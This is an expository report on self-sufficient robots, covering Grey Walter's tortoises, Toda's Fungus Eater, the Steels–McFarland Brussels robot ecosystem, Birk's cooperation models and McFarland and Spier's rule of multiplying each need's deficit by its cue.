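# Self-sufficient robots and motivational autonomy

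## Robots that have to find their own energy

A self-sufficient robot can meet all its essential needs over a long period in a given environment, without a person to change its batteries. Its most pressing need is energy. Research on such robots began with the electromechanical "tortoises" that the physiologist William Grey Walter built in Bristol in the late 1940s. It revived around 1990, when David McFarland, an Oxford biologist who studied animal behaviour, and Luc Steels, an AI researcher in Brussels, began building robots that had to keep themselves charged. McFarland distinguished self-sufficiency from autonomy, which concerns whether an outsider can control the agent. One kind of autonomy, motivational autonomy, is freedom from outside control over which need or activity the agent puts first.

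A robot that has to find its own energy must divide its time between working and recharging. *Embodied Cognitive Science* (Pfeifer and Scheier, 2001) gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans. Collecting cans drains its battery, so it sometimes has to drive to a charging station, where it collects nothing. If it works too long, its battery runs out before it can recharge, but if it charges too long, cans pile up until it can no longer clear them in the time left over from charging. Pfeifer and Scheier call an agent self-sufficient only if it never falls so far behind that it cannot catch up.

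Roboticists call the choice among activities that exclude one another *action selection*. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, points out that a robot can hardly learn when to recharge by trial and error if a single error can leave it stranded. The right choice also depends on *state variables*, which are quantities inside the robot, such as battery charge, that rise and fall with what it does. In an animal, they include blood oxygen and body fat. Animals hold many of their state variables within narrow limits, much as a thermostat holds the temperature of a room, and physiologists call this *homeostasis*. But a thermostat has only one variable to regulate and no other task, whereas the can collector has to neglect one thing to attend to another.

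### Walter's tortoises

Walter mainly studied the brain's electrical activity, and he built the tortoises to test an idea about the brain. According to *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003), he estimated that the brain had ten billion units and saw no prospect of building a working model with that many. He wondered whether the brain's abilities depended less on how many units it had than on how richly they were connected. Even two units, A and B, allow seven patterns: neither is active, only A is, only B is, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other and the behaviour alternates. A machine with two "nerve cells" might therefore do a surprising amount.

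Walter showed the first two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, to the press in December 1949. Each had two vacuum tubes, two relays and two motors, with a photoelectric cell for an eye and a loosely hung shell that closed a switch when it hit an obstacle. The eye sat on the same spindle as the front driving wheel, so it always pointed in the direction of travel. This arrangement produced four patterns of behaviour.

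In the dark, the steering motor turned the spindle continuously while the driving motor ran at half speed, so the tortoise looped across the floor. When the eye detected a moderate light, a relay cut off the steering and put the drive at full speed. The wheel stayed at its current angle, which was usually a little off, so the tortoise drifted until the light left its view. Then scanning started again, and the aiming error shrank with each round. Steering by light in this way is called *phototaxis*, and the correction of an error by its own effects is negative feedback. A very bright light also tripped the other relay, which restarted the steering motor, and the tortoise veered away. The fourth pattern began when the shell touched something. A switch fed the output of the second tube back into the first, and the circuit oscillated about once a second. The machine then butted, turned and recoiled,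 without responding to light, until it was clear of the obstacle.

So that a tortoise could recharge itself, Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a battery charger in a hutch. A freshly charged tortoise swerved away from the lamp because it was too bright. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers weakened, and the lamp stopped repelling the tortoise and instead drew it into the hutch. The charger was meant to hold it there until the battery was full and then release it, after which the lamp would repel it again. The battery's charge altered the tortoise's response to the lamp without a separate gauge to measure it.

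It is much less certain that the scheme worked. Holland found no record of the whole cycle ever running with complete success. Time-exposure photographs, for which Walter fixed a lit candle to the tortoise's back, show Elsie finding her way into the hutch. A BBC newsreel shows her heading straight for it, but somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot. Walter admitted that most of the creatures, left alone, would "perish by the wayside". When the lamp set the original hutch on fire, the replacement got a lamp but no charger. The tortoises are therefore good evidence that a very simple circuit can find a light among obstacles, but weak evidence of self-sufficiency, even though the design was sound in principle.

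Most scientists of the time had little interest in either point. The publicity had been vulgar, and Walter published little technical detail. Boden recounts in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* that professionals generally dismissed the machines as toys for nearly thirty years.

### The Fungus Eater

The other precursor of the Brussels robots existed only on paper. In 1962 (1961 in some accounts), the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda proposed that psychologists study an imaginary robot called the Fungus Eater. It lives alone on a distant planet called Taros, where its one purpose is to collect uranium ore. Moving takes energy, which it gets by eating wild fungi scattered on the ground. It has eyes to detect fungi and ore and a computer to plan with. If its stomach is empty, it can no longer move, which counts as death by starvation. The robot has no feelings or fear of dying, and it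 eats so that it can keep collecting ore.

Toda wanted to understand how people organise their behaviour over time. The method described in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game* (Toda and Miyamae, 1967) was to start with a very simple organism in a very simple environment, work out the best behaviour mathematically, and then gradually make the organism and environment more lifelike. Experiments with human players would show whether the theory was on the right track.

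In their games the robot moves along a chain of forks, using one unit of energy per step. At a fork there may be a lump of ore on one path and a fungus on the other, and the robot can take only one of them. Suppose that ore and fungus always turn up together, with probability *p* at each step, and that a fungus yields *a* units of energy. A robot that eats at every opportunity takes in *pa* units per step on average and uses one. If *pa* is less than one, the robot will eventually starve even if it does nothing but eat, so its best policy is to ignore the fungi and mine until its initial supply runs out. If *pa* is greater than one, the robot gains energy on average by eating. For example, if a fungus yields three units and *p* is 0.4, *pa* is 1.2. A robot with a fixed lifespan should then eat until it has enough energy to last to its final day, and mine from then on.

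The problem becomes harder when ore and fungi turn up independently and the lifespan is finite. The best choice then depends on two state variables, the amount of fungus in the stomach and the time left to live. Toda and Miyamae plotted every possible condition of the robot as a point on a plane with these two quantities as coordinates. A curve separated the conditions in which the robot should eat from those in which it should mine. McFarland later described animals similarly, as points in a space of state variables.

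Miyamae had students at Hokkaido University play this version. Most of them followed a clear rule, but it was generally a straight line where the theory called for a curve, and they did not adjust it when fungi or ore became more or less common. Toda and Miyamae did not trust the result because they suspected that the apparatus, a huge display of coloured lamps that sometimes malfunctioned, had distracted the players.

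The Fungus Eater's stomach has no upper limit, which is an important simplification for anyone who wants to build such a robot. Wawerla objects that this allows it to gather all the food first and all the ore afterwards, so it may have only one real decision to make in its life. A real robot's battery holds a limited charge, so the robot has to stop work repeatedly to refuel and decide each time when to do so.

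### Why the whole agent

Toda's proposal was also a criticism of the psychology of the day, in which experimenters studied memory, perception or learning in isolation, on narrow tasks such as memorising lists of nonsense syllables. In Pfeifer and Scheier's reading, Toda held that one would learn more about intelligence from a complete system, even a simple one, that has to perceive, move, handle objects and decide what to do without a human intermediary. This seems right at least for needs. A person memorising syllables in a laboratory never has to decide whether to stop and look for food, because the experimenter has already decided, so the experiment leaves out the conflict that Toda wanted to study.

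Walter came to a similar position from physiology. In his tortoise, obstacle avoidance overrode light-seeking. This helped the machine reach a light, because butting and turning either cleared the path or took it round the obstacle. Testing the two circuits separately would not have revealed this benefit.

The tortoise had a body and a battery that really ran down, but it had no work, since nothing depended on its exploring the room. The Fungus Eater had work that conflicted with its need for food, but it had no body, and its world contained only what Toda wrote into it. Roboticists still took up the idea, and Pfeifer (1994) named a series of experimental robots the "New Fungus Eaters" in Toda's honour.

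### An ethologist in an AI laboratory

According to his university, the VUB in Brussels, Luc Steels studied at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and in 1983 set up one of the first AI laboratories in Europe. Most AI research at the time modelled intelligence as reasoning over symbols. By about 1990 Steels belonged to a movement called behaviour-based robotics, which drew on biology and linked a robot's sensors to its motors more or less directly, without a central model of the world. This approach renewed interest in Walter's machines.

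In *Intelligence with Representation* (2003), Steels says that he and McFarland began their project around 1990 by reconstructing the tortoise experiment with Lego parts and digital electronics. In an article for the magazine *Cabinet*, he dates the start to the mid-1990s. The earlier date is more likely, because Steels's 1994 paper, *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents*, already reports a working system and credits McFarland with its biological background. Ethology gave Steels concepts for creatures that have several needs at once. McFarland was presumably drawn to robots because he could read their internal states directly, which is difficult with an animal.

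Once the copies of the tortoises were working, McFarland's influence led to a change in the set-up. Steels asks why a robot would ever leave the charging station if staying there guaranteed eternal life. In Walter's design, the charger released the tortoise and the lamp drove it off, but the tortoise gained nothing by leaving. An animal that stops feeding usually has something else it needs to do. McFarland and Steels therefore made leaving necessary for the robots. The lamps drew on the same energy supply as the charger until a robot dimmed them by pushing against their boxes, and other robots needed the charger too.

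The project was "ecological" in that it studied the robot together with its energy supply, its competitors and the work it had to do to keep being able to charge. Steels explicitly compared looking for the charging station to foraging in animals, charging to feeding, and dimming the lamps to getting rid of parasites. On this view, whether a rule such as "recharge at one-third full" is good depends on the environment. It may work well where the charger is close and competitors are few, but be fatal elsewhere.

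The robots also needed something to shift them between charging and work, and for this Steels used the ethologists' concept of *motivation*. A motivation in this sense is an internal state that depends on the agent's own condition and on what it senses around it, and that changes which behaviour occurs. Hunger is the standard example in animals. Unlike the everyday word, the ethological term does not suggest a felt wish or a reason a person could give. In the robots, a motivation for energy grew as the battery emptied and strengthened the steering towards the charger's light. The fading amplifiers in Walter's tortoise had a similar but cruder effect, as a by-product of the circuit. The designers in Brussels made motivation a variable that they could define and adjust.

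A robot can have motivations without any part of it surveying the options and picking one. Steels doubted that robots needed an action-selection mechanism at all. His robots ran all their behaviours at the same time and added up the effects on the motors, so "going to charge" was an observer's description of the result. In this report, "action selection" therefore means the problem that every such robot faces, whatever kind of mechanism solves it.

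A robot of this sort has needs in a physical sense, because it stops without energy. Whether that makes it an agent with purposes is a separate question, and the Fungus Eater shows why it is difficult. Someone watching it eat may think it is trying to survive, though it is built only to collect ore. One question is what the experiments of the 1990s showed about motivation, especially how an agent with several needs can decide which comes first. The other is whether a robot that acts on its own needs is more purposive than one that carries out a task set by someone else.

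## Self-sufficiency in the Brussels robot ecosystem

Whether a robot is self-sufficient depends on its environment and on which of its needs are essential. Wawerla counts a resource as essential if the agent stops working without it, as an animal does without oxygen, water or food. Mates and nesting materials are desirable, but an animal can live without them. A solar-powered robot in the Arctic summer is trivially self-sufficient, because it gets light around the clock without having to do anything.

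A battery-powered robot uses charge whenever it moves, so it is in energy debt nearly all the time. Ieropoulos, who works on robots that collect energy from their surroundings, therefore considers an agent self-sufficient as long as it can recover from any debt in a vital resource.

In the experiment that Steels presented at a conference in Brighton in 1994, robots had to work to regain the charge they spent. Steels called such robots "autonomous agents" and required first of all that they always have enough energy to keep functioning. In McFarland's terms, this requirement is self-sufficiency, not autonomy.

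### The arena

Energy flowed into the arena at a constant rate. Part of it went to a charging station with a blue light and two disks mounted on poles. Each robot had one charging rod at the top and one at the bottom, which touched the disks and drew current when the robot stood between them. The same supply fed yellow lamps in boxes around the arena. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, after which the lamp slowly recovered. The arena also contained plain obstacles that used no energy.

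When all the lamps were fully lit, they drained even the energy stored in the charging station. A robot that stayed there would receive less and less current, so it had to leave to dim lamps before it could charge properly again. Steels, in *The Origins of Intelligence in Artificial Systems* (1995), called the lamps parasites that regrow. They were competitors only in a limited sense, since a lamp had no battery to run down and always returned to full strength. As Steels recalls in *Cabinet*, the experimenters could set how much energy the lamps consumed and how quickly they recovered. These settings determined how much work a robot had to do for its charge.

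Dimming lamps uses energy, but it also increases the supply from which the robot recharges. Collecting cans only uses the can collector's energy, and the benefit goes to whoever wants the cans cleared away. The task and the need for energy are therefore much more closely connected in the Brussels robots than in most working robots, although the designers arranged the connection.

The robots were small vehicles made of Lego parts, with a pocket PC on board. Each had a left and a right motor, bumpers, infrared sensors for detecting obstacles and a sensor for the battery level. Each side of the body had one sensor for blue light and one for yellow. Each robot also had a loudspeaker and a microphone, which the basic controller did not use.

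### Six behaviour systems and two motivations

Steels wrote the controller in PDL, a programming language designed for this kind of robot control. A PDL program consists of quantities, such as the speed of the left wheel, and processes that change them. At the start of each cycle the program freezes all the quantities. Every process reads the frozen values and adds to or subtracts from one or more quantities. The order of the processes makes no difference, because they all read the same frozen values. At the end of the cycle the program sums these contributions, sends the new speeds to the motors and reads the sensors again. The processor ran many cycles a second.

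Six behaviour systems ran this way in every cycle. The simplest, forward movement, adjusted each wheel's speed towards a default. Wawerla gives the default as 150 and the correction per cycle as (150 − *v*)/10, where *v* is the wheel's current speed.

The robot has two systems for dealing with obstacles. When a front bumper touches something, the first system drives both wheels strongly in reverse, one harder than the other, so that the robot backs off and turns away. A touch at the back drives it forwards in the same way. The second system detects infrared light that the robot emits and nearby objects reflect. It slows one wheel relative to the other so that the robot curves away before it hits anything. Steels kept both systems because the infrared one is more efficient but less reliable, since reflection is only a rough guide to where an obstacle is. He also made the robot reduce its infrared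 emission in crowded surroundings, where the reflections would otherwise drive it out of the area.

Blue phototaxis steers the robot towards the charging station. It multiplies the difference between the left and right blue sensors by a weight, adds the result to the right wheel's speed and subtracts it from the left wheel's. If there is more blue light on the left, the right wheel speeds up and the robot turns left. Yellow phototaxis does the same with the yellow sensors to steer the robot towards the boxes. The sixth system, halting while recharging, reduces the speed of both wheels when current is flowing into the battery. The robot cannot sense this current and has to infer it from changes in its battery level.

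Most of these systems need no arbitration. For example, the obstacle avoidance system keeps running when nothing is near the robot, but it has no effect because the sensors contribute nothing. Steels made one exception, for the choice between blue and yellow light, which depends on the two motivations.

The first, the motivation for energy, is called *EnergyDebt* in the program. It is a *deficit*, the distance of a state variable from its best level, and it multiplies the weight of blue phototaxis. The second, *EnergyDrain*, multiplies the weight of yellow phototaxis. Steels designed it to rise when the robot still needs energy but little is left in the station, and to fall as the robot puts out the lamps. The robot has no sensor for the total energy in the arena, so the program uses the yellow light and bumper contacts to register that the robot has been hitting boxes.

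In both cases, an internal need is multiplied by a sensed opportunity. McFarland later made this kind of product an explicit rule for choosing between activities.

### One control cycle

Suppose a robot is driving at a speed of 120 on both wheels, with no obstacle nearby. The charging station is ahead to the left, and the blue sensors read 80 on the left and 60 on the right. A box is ahead to the right, and the yellow sensors read 30 on the left and 40 on the right. The battery is rather low, so blue phototaxis has a total weight of 0.5. Yellow phototaxis has a weight of 0.2. The default speed and the tenth are from Steels's controller, and the other numbers are only illustrative.

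| Contribution | Left wheel | Right wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at the start of the cycle | 120 | 120 |
| Forward movement | +3 | +3 |
| Blue phototaxis | −10 | +10 |
| Yellow phototaxis | +2 | −2 |
| Obstacle avoidance (touch and infrared) | 0 | 0 |
| Halting while recharging | 0 | 0 |
| New speed | 115 | 131 |

The right wheel now turns faster, so the robot veers left towards the charger. With a nearly full battery, the weight of the blue light might be only 0.05. If everything else stays the same, the speeds are 124 on the left and 122 on the right, and the robot drifts towards the box. The battery level changes the robot's direction by changing one weight in the sum, without the program comparing the two destinations.

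The same arithmetic explains how a robot recovers from a collision. If a bump leaves a wheel turning at −100, the gap to the default speed is 250, and forward movement closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each cycle. The wheel's speed rises to −75, −52.5, −32.25 and about −14, and in the fifth cycle the wheel turns forwards again, so the robot needs no timer to end its retreat.

The halting behaviour is harder to reconstruct. It subtracts 150 times a quantity called *EnergyAvailability*, and Wawerla complains that Steels is somewhat imprecise about what this is. A wheel at rest gains 15 per cycle from forward movement, so the two contributions cancel only if the availability is 0.1. A larger value would push the robot backwards out of the station unless something else limited the speed. The principle is clear enough, though. When the battery is nearly full, it draws less current, so the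 braking weakens and the robot rolls out of the station. The robot also rolls out if the lamps recover and leave too little current, even when it is still low on charge. This is useful because a robot that needs charge should leave an empty station to dim lamps.

### Docking and fighting without a program for either

The controller has no instructions for parking in the charging station. A robot attracted by the blue light approaches in a zigzag because each correction overshoots slightly, and it often hits the side of the station. The touch system makes it back off and turn, the light attracts it again from a slightly different angle, and it ends up between the disks. Steels described the parking as reliable and reported that it usually took one or two attempts. He published a trace of one such approach that the laboratory recorded with an overhead camera.

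The attacks on the boxes arise in much the same way. Yellow phototaxis steers the robot towards a lamp, and its momentum carries it into the box. The touch system makes it retreat, but the lamp is still shining, so the robot turns back and hits the box again. This continues until the lamp is dim or *EnergyDrain* has fallen so far that infrared avoidance outweighs the attraction. *The Robot Ecosystem*, a project description from Constructor University, where the project's later developer Andreas Birk went on to work, points out that nobody programmed the number of bumps. The robot hits a lamp more times if the lamp takes more hits to dim.

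Steels calls such results *emergent*, meaning that they arise from several simpler behaviours interacting with a particular environment and have no component of their own. This is true of the program, but the designers built part of the solution to docking into the arena. They put the blue light where following it would lead to the disks, and they housed the lamps in boxes that dimmed when struck. If they had hung the blue light in a corner, the same controller would have taken a robot low on energy there and kept it there.

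Adding up influences has a practical advantage over switching between complete activities. Steels mentions that a robot on its way to the charger may still push against a box it passes, whereas a controller that had selected "recharge" alone would drive by. But a sum can also produce a compromise that serves neither need. If blue light on the left and yellow light on the right pull equally hard, they cancel and the robot drives straight on between them. Steels notes that the reactions to simultaneous touches at the front and back also cancel, so the robot does not change its movement. In a moving robot, small differences will usually break such a tie because the sensor readings change with every cycle, but Steels did not measure how often a robot lost time this way.

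### Specifying behaviours instead of goals

Steels concluded from this design that robot builders should start from the behaviours that an observer should see. The designer builds a system for each behaviour that does not already result from others, makes sure that its influence is compatible with that of the existing systems, and leaves it switched on. Goals are then reached as a side effect, "if one insists on a goal-oriented analysis". The usual method in AI was to start from goals. For the Brussels arena, a designer using that method would write down goals such as "be at the charging station" and "have the lamps dimmed", list the actions that achieve them, and specify what must be true before each action and what becomes true after it. A planning program could then string the actions together.

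Steels's controller also differed from those of other behaviour-based roboticists. In Rodney Brooks's *subsumption architecture*, the best-known design of the time, a higher layer of control can suppress the signals of a lower one. Obstacle avoidance, for example, would switch off forward movement. In Steels's controller, no behaviour system may block another, so avoidance must outweigh forward movement. The controller also uses no sequences of steps, conditional statements or timers. Steels described it as a dynamical system, in which some quantities continuously influence others.

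The experiment supports part of this. The robots docked and dimmed lamps without an explicit goal, in the sense of a stored representation of the state to be reached that guides behaviour. It is much less clear whether designers can do without goals. Steels's first step was to identify the "desirable" behaviours, and in this arena a behaviour was desirable if it helped a robot to stay charged. He also says that an autonomous agent's primary goal is to sustain itself. The goals seem to be in the designer's reasoning about which behaviours to include, rather than in the robot's program.

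The method is also likely to become harder to apply as a robot acquires more needs. With six systems, a designer can check by hand that the influences are compatible. Each additional system can interfere with all the existing ones, and a change in the arena may upset the balance among their weights. Steels acknowledged that only larger experiments could show whether the principles scale up.

In another paper, *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?*, Steels (1995) moved the standard of success from goals to survival, relating intelligence to whether a system's behaviour contributes to maintaining the system. By that standard, the robots should be judged on how well they kept themselves going, but the case study provides the least evidence on this.

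### What the experiment found

Steels reports that his team built the complete ecosystem, with all the behaviours described, and showed that it worked. People who did not know the design thought the robots were cooperating, although nobody had programmed them to. These main results are qualitative. Steels does not say how long a robot survived, how many runs there were or how often one ended with a flat battery. The robots were prototypes, and the laboratory was still building a sturdier version that could run for days. If self-sufficiency is defined as lasting for an extended period, testing it requires runs of that kind.

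There were no control conditions either. The experimenters could have switched off yellow phototaxis to see whether the robots died sooner, or kept the lamps dark to see how much difference the competition made. A robot with fixed weights in place of the two motivations would have been especially informative, because it would have shown whether the motivations improved survival or whether wandering and following lights was enough. The laboratory could probably have collected the necessary data, since by 1995 it was capturing the robots' internal states by radio and broadcasting them over the internet during the Ars Electronica festival.

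*Mutualisms as a framework for multi-robot collaboration* (2025) borrows the concept of fitness from ecology and divides a robot's fitness into two measures, longevity and "task fecundity", or roughly how much of its task it gets done. The two would have been closely related for the Brussels robots, since they had to dim lamps to keep running.

The design easily explains why observers thought the robots were cooperating. There was only one charging station, so while one robot charged, the other was elsewhere and likely to run into boxes. Each lamp it dimmed left more energy for the charging robot. With the basic controller, a robot could detect its companion only as an obstacle, so the robots in effect helped each other without any internal state that concerned the other. Steels does not say how many observers there were or what he asked them, so his account is best taken as an anecdote about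 how readily people see cooperation in such behaviour.

### Could one robot survive alone?

Steels appears to contradict himself in his paper. In describing the set-up, he says that one agent cannot survive alone and that the experimenters arranged this on purpose. Otherwise one robot could occupy the charger indefinitely while the other dimmed lamps until its battery ran out. But in the discussion he says the system works with one agent as well as with two.

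A simple energy budget shows how both statements could be true. Suppose that ten units of energy enter the arena each minute, that the lamps consume all of it when fully lit, and that the station stores nothing. A trip to dim the lamps takes five minutes and uses ten units of the robot's energy. When the robot returns, the lamps are dark but begin to recover at a steady rate. With the same controller, the robot can gain or lose energy depending on how long the lamps take to recover. If they need one minute, the robot receives on average half the supply during that minute, which is five units, and then nothing. It loses five units on every round and will eventually stop. If the lamps need three minutes, it receives fifteen units and gains five. It breaks even if they need two minutes.

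Two robots can keep themselves charged where one would run out of energy, because a robot cannot charge and dim lamps at the same time. If one robot keeps the lamps dark while the other charges for five minutes, the charging robot receives up to fifty units of energy. Even if its companion suppresses only half of the lamps' consumption, the charging robot receives twenty-five units, compared with the ten units spent.

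Since the experimenters could adjust the lamps, Steels may have run a single robot under milder conditions than the set-up he describes. He may also have meant only that all the behaviours functioned with one robot, whether or not it would have survived. The first explanation seems slightly more natural to me only if "works" implies survival, which is unclear from the paper. In his later accounts Steels repeats that one robot could not survive alone, which suggests that he at least intended the set-up to work that way.

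This difference affects what we can conclude from the experiment. If a single robot could keep itself charged, it was self-sufficient, and a companion was at most a help. If it could not, only the pair was self-sufficient, and each robot depended on the other much as it depended on the charging station. A single robot would then count as self-sufficient only in an environment that contained a working companion.

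### Signalling a need

The robots' dependence on each other had a biological model, for which Steels cites McFarland's *Towards Robot Cooperation* (1994). Steels had in mind two birds rearing young, which take turns keeping the eggs warm and going out to feed. Each bird is a complete animal with its own needs, and the arrangement fails if either starves. He contrasted this kind of cooperation with that of insect societies.

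A robot that needed the charging station could signal this through its loudspeaker, and the robot occupying the station could pick up the sound with its microphone and leave. A robot could also switch on an additional light to help another find the station, or switch off the station's light to hide it from a robot that might push it out. Steels called the first behaviour altruistic and the second egoistic, in quotation marks, and wrote that the agents had to find a balance between them.

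A robot can give up the charger without any concern for the other robot. If neither can survive alone, a robot that lets its companion run out of charge will soon find the lamps fully lit and the station empty. It does better to leave as soon as it has enough charge to last until its next turn. This argument depends on the disputed condition that neither robot can survive alone. If one can, the robot in the station loses little by ignoring the other's signal. Robots could also signal falsely. Making a sound takes almost no energy, so a robot that always called for the charger might get more than its share, at least until its companion failed.

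Steels says that his team built an extension in which robots communicated and explicitly "decided" to leave the station at another's request, and that this used the available energy more efficiently. He gives no figures and leaves the details to another paper. The extension also matters to his broader argument, because the basic controller was meant to work without such explicit decisions. In later runs, where robots learned how much to work, two identical robots sometimes settled into a division of labour in which one did twice as much as the other.

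### Birk's later versions

Andreas Birk and his colleagues continued to develop the ecosystem in Brussels. They replaced the blue light with a bright white beacon and gave the boxes modulated light, which robots could distinguish from the beacon. Constructor University describes dimming the lamps as a task that "is paid in energy". The team also added an inhabitant called the head, a camera on a mount that could pan and tilt. It could see better than the vehicles but could not move to the charging station, so it had to cooperate to survive. Other robots needed a reason to supply it with energy, presumably in exchange for what it could see.

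With several robots, work on the lamps becomes a public good, because all of them can use the extra energy no matter who does the work. Birk modelled this as a *prisoner's dilemma* with many players, a game in which each player does better by not contributing, though all do better if everyone contributes than if no one does. *Learning to Trust* (Birk 2001) uses a version in which contributions vary continuously. Each agent has a cooperation level *x* between 0 and 1 and invests *cx*. Everyone in the group receives the same return, *gm*, where *m* is the group's average cooperation level, so an agent's payoff is *gm* − *cx*.

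If every agent cooperates fully, each gains *g* − *c*, which is positive when *g* is greater than *c*. But in a group of ten, an agent that switches from no cooperation to full cooperation raises the average level of cooperation by only a tenth, so it invests *c* and gets back *g*/10. Unless *g* is more than ten times *c*, the agent gains more by leaving the work to the other nine. In the arena, the investment corresponds to ramming boxes and the return to the current at the charging station.

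Birk simulated a society of 100 agents that formed groups of ten and played fifty games before regrouping. Each agent had a set of strategies and learned from its payoffs which to prefer. One strategy, "justified snobism", contributes slightly more than the group's last average if the agent lost nothing in the previous game, and exactly the average otherwise. Other strategies match the average, contribute just below it, cheat occasionally or never contribute. The agents also displayed labels, which had no meaning at first, and learned which labels to trust when choosing partners.

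Cooperation rose on average but was fragile. Once most agents were cooperative and trusted certain labels, an agent that tried a selfish strategy under a trusted label gained a lot and repeated it. Others learned to do the same, and cooperation broke down until there was too little left to exploit for selfishness to be worthwhile. The society then recovered. In an earlier study, *Boosting cooperation by evolving trust* (2000), Birk had used evolution instead of learning and found that stable trust could emerge and that it promoted cooperation. The difference is that evolution can eliminate a selfish strategy from the population, whereas a learning agent can still return to it.

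These results concern simulated agents, and Birk measured cooperation levels and payoffs, not battery charge or survival. In the game, an agent can exploit its partners indefinitely, because a bad payoff only changes their preferences. But Steels observed that in the arena, a robot that left too much of the work to its companion would cause the companion to run out of energy, and would then die as well.

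## Motivation as a trade-off between competing needs

Steels could build the Brussels robots' controller without settling how strong one need must be, in general, to outweigh another. McFarland had studied that question in animals since the 1970s, and in the 1990s he and Emmet Spier turned his answer into a rule for robots. Under this rule, an agent that can do only one thing at a time should do whatever most quickly lowers the total cost of its unmet needs.

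### A space with a lethal boundary

McFarland and Houston (1981) described an animal by the smallest set of state variables that captures its condition, such as its temperature, hunger, thirst and blood oxygen. Each variable is one axis of a space, and the animal's condition is a point in that space. Whatever the animal does moves the point. Running, for example, lowers its energy reserves and raises its temperature.

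Some positions in the space are fatal. A mammal dies if its body temperature goes too high or too low, and any agent stops if its energy runs out. These limits together form the *lethal boundary*, and an agent's *viability* is how far it stays from that boundary. An agent can be well within its limits on most axes and still be in danger, because crossing the boundary on any one axis is fatal.

Wawerla modifies this account for robots because some of their state variables have no lethal limit. For example, collecting a lot of ore does not harm a mining robot. Its battery has an upper limit, but continuing to charge beyond it only wastes time.

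A harder problem is that the space does not rank the conditions inside the boundary. Wawerla imagines someone who is half a litre short of water and at the ideal body temperature. If drinking the half litre also raises the person's temperature by one degree, is the person better off? The axes have different units, and the geometry does not specify how to weigh litres against degrees.

### Why need and opportunity multiply

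Sibly and McFarland had already proposed a cost function in 1976. In Wawerla's account, they argued that cost should grow faster than the deficit, so that the most critical variables count for most, and they chose the square of the deficit purely for mathematical reasons. For an agent with two needs, whose deficits are *d*₁ and *d*₂, the total cost is

*C* = *d*₁² + *d*₂²

Suppose the deficits are 60 and 30. Reducing the larger by one unit lowers the cost by 119, from 3,600 to 3,481, while the same reduction in the smaller lowers it by only 59.

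How quickly an agent can reduce a deficit depends on its surroundings. Sibly and McFarland distinguished the *availability* of a resource, *r*, from its *accessibility*, *k*, which limits how fast the agent can consume it. A large bowl of soup is highly available, but it is not very accessible to someone with chopsticks. While the agent consumes the resource for its first need, *d*₁ falls at the rate *r*₁*k*₁, and the cost therefore falls at the rate 2*d*₁*r*₁*k*₁. If it attends to its second need, the cost falls at the rate 2*d*₂*r*₂*k*₂. The factor of two is the same on both sides, so the agent should attend to its first need whenever

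*d*₁*r*₁*k*₁ > *d*₂*r*₂*k*₂

and to its second need when the right-hand side is larger.

The rule considers only how fast the cost is falling now, but under certain conditions it is also the best policy over time. If an animal is due a short bout of eating and a short bout of drinking, it ends up in the same condition whichever comes first, but it benefits from the earlier bout for longer. It should therefore start with the bout that lowers the cost faster, which is the one with the larger product. This argument assumes that switching activities takes no time or energy and that neither opportunity gets worse in the meantime. Both assumptions may fail for a robot that has to cross a room to reach its charger.

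Spier and McFarland first tested the rule in a 1996 simulation in which accessibility depended on the agent's tool, as it does with the spoon and the chopsticks. An agent that chose by the product of the three quantities did better than both an agent that never used a tool and one that always used one. This supports including accessibility in the calculation, but the test was not very demanding because neither of the other agents could adapt its tool use to the situation.

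### A robot with work to do and a battery to charge

In *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, McFarland and Spier (1997) merged availability and accessibility into a single quantity for physical robots, the *cue*. The cue is the strength of an opportunity to reduce a deficit, which the robot calculates from current sensor readings, such as the brightness of the charger's lamp. The robot multiplies each deficit by its cue and carries out the activity with the larger product. This rule selects one activity, whereas Steels's controller blended such products in the motors.

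In the following example, the battery holds 100 units and the energy deficit is the amount missing from it. The work deficit measures how far the robot has fallen behind with its work. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Energy: deficit × cue | Work: deficit × cue | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger in sight, battery at 40 | 60 × 0.3 = 18 | 30 × 0.8 = 24 | Works |
| Charger in sight, battery at 15 | 85 × 0.3 = 25.5 | 25 × 0.8 = 20 | Recharges |
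| Charger out of sight, battery at 15 | 85 × 0 = 0 | 25 × 0.8 = 20 | Works |
| The same, with an ambient cue of 0.25 | 85 × 0.25 = 21.25 | 25 × 0.8 = 20 | Looks for the charger |

With the battery at 40, the robot needs energy more than it needs to work, but it keeps working because the opportunity for work is so much better. By the time the battery is down to 15, the need for energy has grown enough to make up for the weaker cue for recharging, and the robot recharges.

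This outcome depends on cost growing with the square of the deficit. If cost grew with the cube, the robot would have to multiply each cue by the deficit squared. It would then recharge with the battery still at 40, since 60² × 0.3 is 1,080 and 30² × 0.8 is only 720. Sibly and McFarland chose the squared cost for mathematical reasons, but it also affects how much danger a robot accepts to do its work.

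When the charger is out of sight, its cue is zero. The product of cue and energy deficit is then also zero, however empty the battery, so the robot keeps working until its battery runs out. Spier's remedy was an *ambient cue*, a small value the cue keeps even when the robot senses nothing. Wawerla describes it as the robot's trust that the resource is available somewhere.

The size of the ambient cue affects whether and when the robot starts looking for a charger. At 0.1, even an empty battery would give a product of only 10, and the robot would still run out of power while working. At 0.25, it starts looking once the energy deficit passes 80, which leaves a fifth of its charge for the search. Treating this number as trust is also odd. If chargers are scarce, a robot has less reason to trust that one is near, which suggests a smaller cue. But a smaller cue makes it start looking later, even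 though scarcity is a reason to start earlier.

Using a lamp's brightness as the cue also weakens the argument from squared costs. That argument concerned the rate at which consumption reduces a deficit, but brightness mostly depends on the lamp's distance, and a robot's energy deficit keeps growing while it drives to the charger. Using brightness to discount distant opportunities seems a sensible rule of thumb, but it no longer follows from the mathematics.

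### The cost of changing over

An animal that attended only to its deficits could waste most of its time switching between them, which Tyrrell (1993) calls *dithering* in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*. Tyrrell describes an animal that stands between food and water and is equally short of both. It goes to the food and eats a little, which leaves it more thirsty than hungry. It then walks to the water and drinks a little, which leaves it more hungry than thirsty, so it goes back to the food.

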